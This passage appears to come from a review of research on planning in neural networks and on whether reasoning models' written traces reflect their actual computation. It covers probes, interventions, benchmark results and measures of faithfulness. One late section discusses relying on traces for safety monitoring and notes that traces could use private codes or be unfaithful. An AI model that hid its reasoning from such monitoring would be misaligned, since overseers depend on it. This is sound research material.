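In the third row, the network's activations contain fairly good information about the next box, but changing that information hardly ever changed what the network did. A probe alone could not have shown this. The plan that guides its behaviour seems to consist of box movements, which the probe could predict up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

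Interventions on box movements often failed because the network avoided pushing boxes to where they would get stuck. To allow for this, the best-case column counts a success if any of the three other directions works, which also gives the intervention more chances to succeed by luck.

Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, independently found plans in the same kind of network and steered the network by altering those plans. Taufeeque and colleagues say those tests used simple, handmade levels, while their own used hard ones. A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), found many parts of the network's state that directly represent a tendency to move in a particular direction, either soon or later.

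Extra computation improves the plan. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the network wait six steps before its first move, it solved 4.7% more levels. During the wait, the plan the probe read became longer and more accurate. The network also learned to gain time by walking in circles before moves it could not undo. Its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times.

An onlooker would see pointless steps, much as a reader of a swapped trace sees irrelevant lines. Unlike filler in a transformer, though, waiting gives a recurrent network a longer chain of dependent computations, because the network passes its whole state to the next step.

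Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching for one. They define search as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. They saw the network drop one plan for another, but found no sign that it held several at once or compared their values. The benefit of waiting was also unrelated to how many states A∗ explores on the same level. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense and instead improves a single plan step by step. It may be searching in a way their probes missed.

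### Signals of a dead end

A model that writes out a search might also track internally how the search is going. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in a small transformer with three million parameters. They trained it on correct search traces, including steps back to earlier states, from a modified version of A∗ solving Countdown with six numbers. The model reached the target on 71% of new problems, and 96% of its arithmetic steps were legal.

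Nwadike and colleagues label each state in a written search by whether the target is still reachable from it without backtracking. In the earlier Countdown example, where the target is 16, the state 18, 11 is a dead end because no operation on those numbers gives 16. The target is still reachable from the state 18, 2 because 18 − 2 = 16.

The paper's example of a dead end is wrong. The target is 425, and the remaining numbers, 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450, can still reach it: 10 ÷ 10 = 1, 3 − 1 = 2, 50 ÷ 2 = 25 and 450 − 25 = 425. This may be a mistake only in the illustration, but if the program that labelled the states made similar mistakes, some of the probes' training labels were wrong.

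Linear probes could recover reachability from the activations to a substantial degree. They could also predict whether the final answer would be right, better than chance from early in the trace. These predictions of the final answer were best near the end, when the probe ranked a random successful trace above a random unsuccessful one about 94% of the time, but by then the model had already written down most of the evidence.

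Interventions did not improve the search. Nwadike and colleagues added the directions they had found to the model's activations, varying the layer, the point in the trace and the strength. In the main comparison on 256 problems, no setting corrected more than five answers, and the settings that corrected five also made three or four correct answers wrong. Intervening at many points mostly made the results worse.

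So the model's activations carry information about whether it is on the right track, but pushing them towards "on the right track" doesn't put the model on the right track. This is not very surprising, because a signal that a state is promising doesn't specify which numbers to combine. The push could even do harm by making the model less likely to leave a dead end. A more direct test of whether the model uses the signal would be to push the activations towards "dead end" at a promising state and count how often the model then goes back. The interventions did change how often the model went back, but not consistently.

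### Reasoning steps that are never written

Some experimental models replace written reasoning steps with latent ones. At each latent step, the model feeds its last-layer vector back in as the next input instead of turning it into a token. These steps leave no text to check, so researchers must try to decode the vectors. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studies two such methods, Coconut and CODI, in two small language models. Each model takes six latent steps before it answers.

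Dilgren and Wiegreffe first checked whether the latent steps matter. On two sets of logic problems, the models nearly always gave the same answer when they had to skip all six steps. The steps had seemed to help on one of these sets, where a Coconut model got 98.0% right, compared with 76.0% for a model trained on answers alone. Dilgren and Wiegreffe then trained models that could answer either directly or after latent steps. Coconut's direct answers were as accurate as its answers after latent steps, and CODI's accuracy differed by at most 0.4 points. The advantage came from training on reasoning steps, not from using them to answer. Much of Dualformer's advantage in mazes also came from training.

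This result also weakens an earlier claim that Coconut models solve these logic problems by running a parallel breadth-first search in their latent steps. The models might still search while they read the problem.

On grade-school arithmetic, the latent steps did matter, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe could often decode them. In one problem, a woman solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. For each latent vector, they listed the ten tokens it most resembled. The lists contained 30, then 40, then 70, the intermediate results and the answer in the right order.

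They found a complete correct solution in 65% to 93% of the problems that the model answered correctly, depending on the model, and in 24% to 36% of those it got wrong. As a control, they looked for solutions to five other problems of the same length and found at least one only 2% to 8% of the time. The higher figures count numbers from the question as available at every step. Without this allowance, the rates for three of the four models fell to between 8% and 17%, because their latent steps mostly hold results rather than the numbers used to compute them.

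The researchers also changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded result changed to match. When they required every check to succeed, they could confirm a whole solution for 67% of the most readable model's correct answers. This shows that the latent steps respond to the problem, but not that the answer depends on them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge this and describe the decoding evidence as correlational. They also note that both methods train models on correct written solutions, so models that learn latent reasoning in other ways may be harder to read.

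### Looking inside a model trained on swapped traces

All these networks learned from correct answers, correct traces or rewards, so they are not direct evidence of what a model trained on swapped traces does as it writes. But they make two explanations of that model's success more plausible. The merging of reachable sets suggests that the model could find a route as it reads the maze, before the trace begins. The tree model's use of commas suggests that it could also work on the route while it writes the irrelevant trace.

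Activation patching could test whether the model uses the trace as working memory. A researcher would give the model two different mazes, force it to write the same trace for both, and copy the activations at the trace positions from one run into the other. The trace text is identical in both runs, so any effect on the plan would have to come from what the network computed at those positions. If the plan got worse or changed to suit the other maze, the trace would be serving as working memory. If the plan stayed the same, the model would be finding its route from the maze description alone, and the irrelevant trace would have helped only during training.

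## What reasoning models' traces show about planning

Reasoning models plan better than earlier language models, but the gains are uneven. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) criticizes how people read these models' traces, yet credits models such as DeepSeek's R1 with leading recent advances in planning and problem solving. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests in which o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, solved 10–12% of Sokoban puzzles on its own and about 43% with an external planning program.

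In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) gave four later models 21 kinds of grid puzzle, with 105 puzzles at each of four difficulty levels.

| Model | Trivial | Human easy | Human normal | Human hard | Average tokens, trivial / hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.8% | 69.5% | 58.1% | 5.7% | 4,154 / 19,862 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.1% | 53.3% | 44.8% | 0.0% | 7,695 / 36,787 |
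| Kimi K2 | 77.1% | 56.2% | 41.0% | 1.0% | 10,602 / 61,307 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.5% | 44.8% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 10,257 / 23,609 |

GPT-5 solved six of the hardest puzzles, Kimi K2 solved one, and the other two models solved none. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. Neither study tested the same models without their intermediate text, so the scores don't show how much the models depend on writing it.

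### Four explanations for the gains

The most natural reading of a reasoning model's trace is that the text carries out a search. On this reading, the model generates a move, writes down the resulting state, backtracks when it reaches a dead end, and bases its plan on what the search finds.

The search could also take place in the network's layers, with the text storing partial results. Small transformers can find routes internally, and a large model might similarly search a few moves ahead, write down where it got to and continue from there.

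Alternatively, the model may answer without searching at all. During training, a checker tests many proposed answers, and the model becomes more likely to propose the kind that pass. Kambhampati and colleagues describe this as building the checker's signal into the model's weights.

They also speculate that the model learns to write whatever text brings the current problem closer to those it trained on, and that this text need not be true or even readable.

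To see how the predictions differ, suppose a model solving a Sokoban puzzle writes that a box is in column 2. An experimenter then changes the 2 to a 3 in the model's text and lets the model continue.

| Explanation | What the text should look like | Effect of moving the box in the text | Effect of cutting the text short |
|---|---|---|---|
| the text executes a search | legal states, alternatives and few repeats | the model plans from the false position | accuracy falls unless the search has already reached the goal |
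| the search is internal and the text stores results | correct results with steps missing between them | the plan changes if the model looks up this result later | accuracy falls as the model has fewer results to build on |
| training against a checker shapes the answers | anything that tended to accompany correct answers | little or none | little or none on familiar kinds of puzzle |
| the text steers towards familiar problems | familiar phrases and formats, whether or not they are true | little or none if the text still looks familiar | accuracy falls even if the missing part had no correct steps |

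These explanations can be combined. For instance, a model might recognise a good first move from training and then use its written reasoning to search for the rest.

### Which models show their traces

Kambhampati and colleagues say that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic charge users for the intermediate tokens of their leading models but do not show them the actual tokens. OpenAI's o1 sometimes gives a summary instead. DeepSeek's R1 shows all of its intermediate tokens. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models divide their output into "analysis", "commentary" and "final" channels, and the analysis channel seems to contain the raw intermediate tokens.

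Access to traces has also varied over time. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli could quote the thinking text of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025). Berdoz and colleagues analysed traces only from open models, so they could not examine those of GPT-5, the best puzzle solver they tested.

### One box in a corridor

Monti and colleagues tested R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120B on what may be the simplest possible Sokoban puzzles. Each is a corridor one cell wide, with the player at one end, the dock at the other and a single box between them. The player solves it by moving in the same direction until the box reaches the dock. The corridors were 5 to 100 cells long and ran in four directions, and each model tried every puzzle eight times. A plan counted as correct only if it had exactly the right number of moves.

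The models did well on short corridors, got rapidly worse at intermediate lengths and failed almost completely on long ones. Monti and colleagues interpret the breakdown beyond about 25 to 30 moves as a fundamental limit on planning ahead.

But there is nothing to search for in a corridor, because the player never has to choose between routes. The task is mainly to count cells, and Monti and colleagues themselves attribute most of the errors to miscounting. If a model has a probability *p* of losing count at each cell, it gets a corridor of length ℓ right with probability

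(1 − *p*)^ℓ.

With *p* = 0.02, that is 60% for 25 cells and 13% for 100, so a small, constant error rate could produce much of the decline.

A second experiment supports this explanation. GPT-5-mini described the puzzle in a formal planning language for a conventional planner to solve, but this helped only modestly. Syntax errors occurred just seven times in 320 attempts. In many of the failures, GPT-5-mini had written a well-formed description of the wrong puzzle, and the planner's solution stopped short of the dock.

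Monti and colleagues also report illegal moves. Some plans put the player on the dock, and the researchers take this as a sign that the model ignored the box. However, they calculated the player's final position without accounting for obstacles. A model that counted one cell too many would get the same result, even if it represented the box correctly.

The loops are better evidence about the traces. On long corridors, the models often repeated the same action or line of thought until they reached the 32,768-token limit. Traces grew longer with the corridor, and they grew 1.7 to 2.2 times as fast when the answer was wrong. A program that recorded which states it had visited would not get stuck this way.

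### Wandering through the possibilities

Lu and colleagues argue that reasoning models wander instead of exploring systematically. They call an exploration systematic if every step is a legal move from the previous state, if it reaches a goal, and if it has no superfluous states. A state is superfluous if removing it, alone or with others, would not break the sequence or lose a goal or a dead end.

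Taken literally, this definition excludes A∗. When A∗ leaves one branch of a maze for a more promising one, the next cell it closes usually doesn't border the last one it closed. The definition suits depth-first search, in which the searcher walks back from each dead end. A trace can therefore fail Lu and colleagues' test and still record a sound search.

Their mathematical argument doesn't depend on this detail. Suppose that *m* solutions lie at the ends of a tree that branches in two at each of *d* levels, and that the model explores a given branch with probability *q*. They give the probability of finding at least one solution as

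1 − (1 − *q*^(*d*−1))^*m*.

With *q* = 0.95 and ten solutions, a model would almost always succeed at a depth of 10 but only 57% of the time at a depth of 50. With one solution, it would succeed 63% of the time at a depth of 10 and 8% at a depth of 50. An unsystematic model can therefore look reliable on shallow problems with many solutions. The formula treats the solutions as independent, although solutions in the same part of a tree share branches.

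To find such failures in real traces, Lu and colleagues gave models eight tasks with strict rules for writing each step, so that a program could check the steps. They describe eight types of error, including states outside the problem, returns to the wrong earlier state, and conclusions that contradict the trace.

One task is the 24 game, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. With 12, 13, 2 and 8, one model tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 several times before it gave the correct answer, 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). Another repeated the same loop 90 times and ran out of tokens. The first model generated and tested alternatives, though inefficiently. If its answer came from those tests, it was searching but keeping poor track of what it had already tried.

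These examples show that errors occur, but not how often. For a quantitative test, Lu and colleagues asked six models, including R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3, to list every distinct ordering of a set of items. All six found a smaller share as the number of orderings increased, and the smaller models declined faster. However, listing thousands of orderings takes so much text that even a systematic program would eventually reach the same token limits. A planner also usually needs only one solution, so missing some matters less in planning than in this task.

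### Focused and diffuse traces

Berdoz and colleagues turn free-form traces into graphs. GPT-5.2 divides a trace into claims, such as "the cell at row 3 and column 4 is 9", and GPT-5-mini links each claim to the earlier claims it follows from. A program then checks the claims against the puzzle. They demonstrate the method on Tents, a puzzle about placing tents beside trees on a grid.

Some claims in a reasoning trace are part of the solution or lead to it, while others do neither. Among traces that solved the puzzle, those with a larger share of claims that supported the solution also tended to have a larger share of correct claims (*r* = 0.58). Berdoz and colleagues conclude that exploration away from the solution is a major source of errors.

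The correlation has at least two other possible causes. The claims that make up a correct solution are true by definition, and those that lead to it are probably true as well. If *s* is the share of solution-supporting claims, *a* their accuracy and *b* the accuracy of the rest, then

overall accuracy = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*.

With *a* = 95% and *b* = 70%, overall accuracy rises from 80% to 90% as *s* goes from 0.4 to 0.8, even if the exploration caused no mistakes. Harder puzzles may also lead to both more exploration and more errors. The number of claims in a trace correlated even more strongly with accuracy, at −0.67.

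Berdoz and colleagues also measure how concentrated a trace is. They imagine a quantity that starts at the claims with no premises, flows along the links and divides equally wherever a claim leads to several others. If *N* is the number of claims, *K* the smallest number needed to state the solution, and *H* the entropy of the flow (a measure of how widely it spreads), the efficiency of the trace is

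η = (log *N* − *H*) / (log *N* − log *K*).

For a trace of 100 claims with a ten-claim solution, the efficiency η is 1 if the flow divides evenly among just ten claims and 0 if it divides evenly among all 100. Efficiency barely correlated with the number of tokens (*r* = −0.05). Longer traces tended to contain more checking relative to the work that produced the solution (*r* = 0.53). Failed traces were less than half as efficient as successful ones, and their first error came earlier.

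The measure can differ greatly between traces that reach the same answer. Qwen3 235B solved the same puzzle twice, once with a focused trace and once with a diffuse one. This could mean that the answer didn't depend on the steps in the trace, but a real search with random choices would also vary from run to run.

The links are less certain than the checked claims. In a manual review of 200 inferences, 75.5% were fully correct. More importantly, a link shows only that one statement follows from another in the text. The network may not have used the first to produce the second. The graphs can therefore help assess whether traces are coherent and accurate, but they cannot show that traces are faithful.

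### Changing the text

None of these three studies edited a trace to see whether the answer changed. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that did so in other tasks. In 2023, before the current reasoning models, Lanham and colleagues found that paraphrasing a model's written reasoning, cutting it short or inserting errors often left the answer unchanged. This suggests that an answer can depend only weakly on the reasoning written before it.

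However, the answer may stay the same after an error is inserted into the trace because the question was easy enough to answer without the trace. The model may also have corrected the error, which it could do only by reading the trace.

Other tests add a hint to the question and check whether the reasoning text mentions it. Nwadike and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava (2025), who object that a hint can influence the answer through the reasoning text without being mentioned there. Zaman and Srivastava argue that measured faithfulness can be much higher under other criteria.

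Resampling tests whether a step matters without inserting artificial errors. Researchers go back to the point just before the step, let the model write many new continuations, and compare the answers with those it gives when the step stays in place. In Sokoban, they could test the sentence "pushing this box left would trap it". If continuations without this warning failed more often, the sentence or what follows from it would matter to the plan. *Thought Anchors* (2025) studies which steps in a trace matter to the model's reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues explicitly exempt such work from their criticism because it studies how the tokens help the model, not what they mean to a user.

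### The argument against calling it reasoning

Kambhampati and colleagues point out that outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards correct answers regardless of the text before them, so nothing guarantees that the text is right. That doesn't make the text meaningless, because training can still favour steps that tend to lead to correct answers.

They also argue that the text sounds like human reasoning because the models learned from human writing. Words such as "hmm" and "wait" may imitate how people write when they solve problems. They add that a person who says "aha" has changed their mind, whereas the only change in a model that writes "aha" is one more token in its input.

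The point about imitation is sound, so fluent text is little evidence of anything. The point about "aha" is too strong. The network computes new vectors in every layer before it writes the word, and later positions can draw on them. It might have detected a contradiction during that computation and written "aha" as a result, but only experiments can show whether it did.

Most of the evidence from Kambhampati and colleagues comes from models whose traces a program can check. In mazes, swapped traces often worked as well as correct ones, but in arithmetic word problems they did not help. Kambhampati and colleagues also count Dualformer as a success for wrong traces because, they say, removing steps destroys a trace's meaning. However, the steps that remained were still true of the maze.

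They also reject trace length as a measure of effort. They argue that the reinforcement learning used on R1 encourages longer responses because it divides the final reward equally among all tokens, and that researchers have mistaken the extra length for better reasoning. This is a reason not to treat growth in length during training as progress. A trained model may still write more on harder problems, as the models in the corridor test did.

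Their last point comes from a study by members of the group, in which people who could not check an answer themselves were more likely to accept a wrong one if they saw the model's trace or a summary of it. That is a good reason to be careful about showing traces to users. But the result is evidence about how persuasive traces are, not whether they are faithful, since a trace that faithfully reported a mistaken computation could mislead people just as much.

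Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that people should stop looking for meaning in intermediate tokens and base their trust on checking the answers. They say the tokens may sometimes have a meaning people can interpret, but need not. The evidence supports that claim, but the advice to stop looking depends on a stronger one, that the text is usually uninformative in the models people use.

### From maze models to large models

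The maze experiments show that better plans don't prove a model's traces are meaningful. One counterexample is enough to invalidate that inference, whatever the model's size. But the experiments don't show that R1's traces are as irrelevant to its answers as swapped traces are to the mazes they accompany.

The maze model could gain nothing from randomly assigned traces, but R1 wrote its own text during reinforcement learning. That training could have taught R1 to use its earlier steps. It could also have taught R1 to use words in ways a human reader wouldn't recognize, so we still can't tell whether R1's intermediate tokens carry their ordinary meaning.

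Prior knowledge also matters. The pretrained Qwen3-8B is closer to a deployed model than the maze models trained from scratch, and on some mazes it did benefit from traces that matched those mazes.

Kambhampati and colleagues print a free-form planning trace from R1. The problem uses arbitrary names for its actions and conditions, and the goal is for object c to "crave" object a. R1 writes a plan of four actions (feast d from c, succumb d, attack c, overcome c from a) and then goes through their requirements. Before the last action, it writes that "Province a" is still present because no earlier action removed it, and that "Pain c" is true, so the action is possible.

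A program could check each of these statements against the rules of the problem. When a problem has formal rules, researchers can test many of the claims in a trace, as Berdoz and colleagues did for puzzles. Kambhampati and colleagues say it is far from clear how to verify such long texts, which may be true of a text as a whole. Researchers could then change "Province a is still present" to "Province a is gone" to test whether R1 relies on its own record of the state.

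### Three replies

Natural-language traces may inherit meaning from pretraining. A model trained on ordinary text has learned that "the box is in a corner" makes "it cannot move" more likely. If it writes the first sentence in a trace, the same association should affect what it writes next. This idea fits the finding that shuffling the steps in mathematics solutions hurts performance.

Kambhampati and colleagues respond that any such meaning may be accidental and could fade with more reinforcement learning. Qwen showed some sign of this in Countdown, where it gradually stopped commenting on its attempts. But it still wrote them out in ordinary arithmetic, so the text became less like human speech but remained readable. Experiments with longer training would be needed to show how far this goes.

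A different reply is that hard problems require a model to write out computation in its text. Nwadike and colleagues define a search as a series of steps in which each result determines what to do next and when to stop. Because a network's layers limit how many such steps it can perform before writing a token, they conclude that evaluators can assess reasoning only if it appears in the intermediate output.

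Their definition is broader than the working definition of genuine search used for the mazes because it doesn't require alternatives. Following a single chain of links back from a goal would qualify. The argument about layers has the same limits as the argument from opaque serial depth. It applies only to problems with many dependent steps, and it doesn't rule out a private code.

The reply that assumes the least is that text can be informative without being a faithful report. A doctor can learn something from a patient's account of an illness even if the patient is wrong about its cause. On the hardest arithmetic word problems, a model answered correctly far more often after a valid trace than after an invalid one, so checking the trace would help predict whether the answer was correct, whatever computation produced it. The same check would not help with maze models trained on swapped traces.

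This disagreement affects proposals to read traces as a safety check. Kambhampati and colleagues think it unwise to rely on traces in safety-critical settings until there is more than circumstantial evidence that they correspond to the model's internal computation. They recommend checking the model's answers and decisions independently. Korbak and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, call monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity" and urge developers to keep traces readable enough for it. Checking a plan can establish whether it works, but it may not reveal why the model chose it, which is what people who monitor traces hope to learn.

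### Tokens as a record of state

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) accept that intermediate tokens help produce the answer and sometimes read like logical steps towards it, but deny that the tokens explain how the model computed it. In their view, the tokens store the state of a computation between one run of the network and the next.

They compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. The person would write down whatever helped them continue. Some calculations would never appear on the board, and the notes might be in a private shorthand. An outsider could easily misread the notes, even though the person would need them to solve the problem.

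Formally, if *S*ₖ is the text after *k* steps and *M* is the model, then

*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ followed by *M*(*S*ₖ).

Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each new number is the first number times the last, plus the second times the second-to-last, and so on. For example, 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A program that writes down the sequence needs the earlier numbers to continue, but the multiplications don't appear in its output.

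The written numbers can also be incomplete or misleading. A program that calculated two numbers at a time and wrote only the second would produce 1, 5, 42. Another could add 10 to each number when writing it and subtract 10 when reading it. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which looks wrong to a reader but works for the program.

The examples show clearly how a trace can be essential to an answer and still explain it poorly. But the framework is hard to test as an account of what a particular model does, because the formula holds for every language model that writes one token at a time. That includes a maze model trained on swapped traces, even though its training gives it no reason to use the trace. We can call that trace "state" without knowing whether changing it would change the plan.

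The whiteboard comparison also fails for filler tokens. A row of dots would be useless to someone with no memory, but it can help a transformer because the vectors at those positions hold results that appear nowhere in the text. Levy and colleagues note that each token adds a little computing capacity, whatever its content. They are right that the network could recompute all these vectors from the text, but a reader who has only the text cannot recompute them.

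### Standards of evidence

Nwadike and colleagues propose three levels of evidence for claims about reasoning. Level 0 evidence is only whether answers are correct. Level 1 also includes the traces, but nobody tests them. At Level 2, someone must check the steps, preferably with a program. On this scale, the scores in the corridor study are Level 0, and the loops that Monti and colleagues noticed in the traces are closer to Level 1. The maze validator and the claim checks by Berdoz and colleagues meet Level 2.

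For Level 2, Nwadike and colleagues recommend two measures. The step validity rate is the average share of valid steps in a trace, and the verified solution rate is the share of traces in which every step is valid. The two can differ greatly when traces are long, as in mazes, because even a tiny error rate per step can make many traces invalid. Debates about whether traces are "mostly valid" often depend on which measure people mean.

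Neither measure tests whether the model uses the trace. Nwadike and colleagues therefore suggest changing steps that should affect the answer and measuring how often the answer changes as expected, a frequency they call the intervention faithfulness rate. A high rate would be good evidence that the text influences the answer, but a low rate would be harder to interpret because a model that corrects the altered step would also score low. Researchers could reduce this problem by checking the text generated after the change for such corrections.

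They also recommend measuring accuracy when the model has to stop after different numbers of tokens. Averaging the results gives one score, which is higher when the model reaches the answer early. The curve of accuracy against token budget is more useful than the average for explaining planning gains. If a model plans almost as well after 100 tokens as after 10,000, most of its text contributes little to the plan. If accuracy keeps rising with the budget, the model could be using the text to search, store results or gain room for hidden computation. Replacing part of the trace with filler of the same length would help separate the effect of its content from that of the extra token positions.
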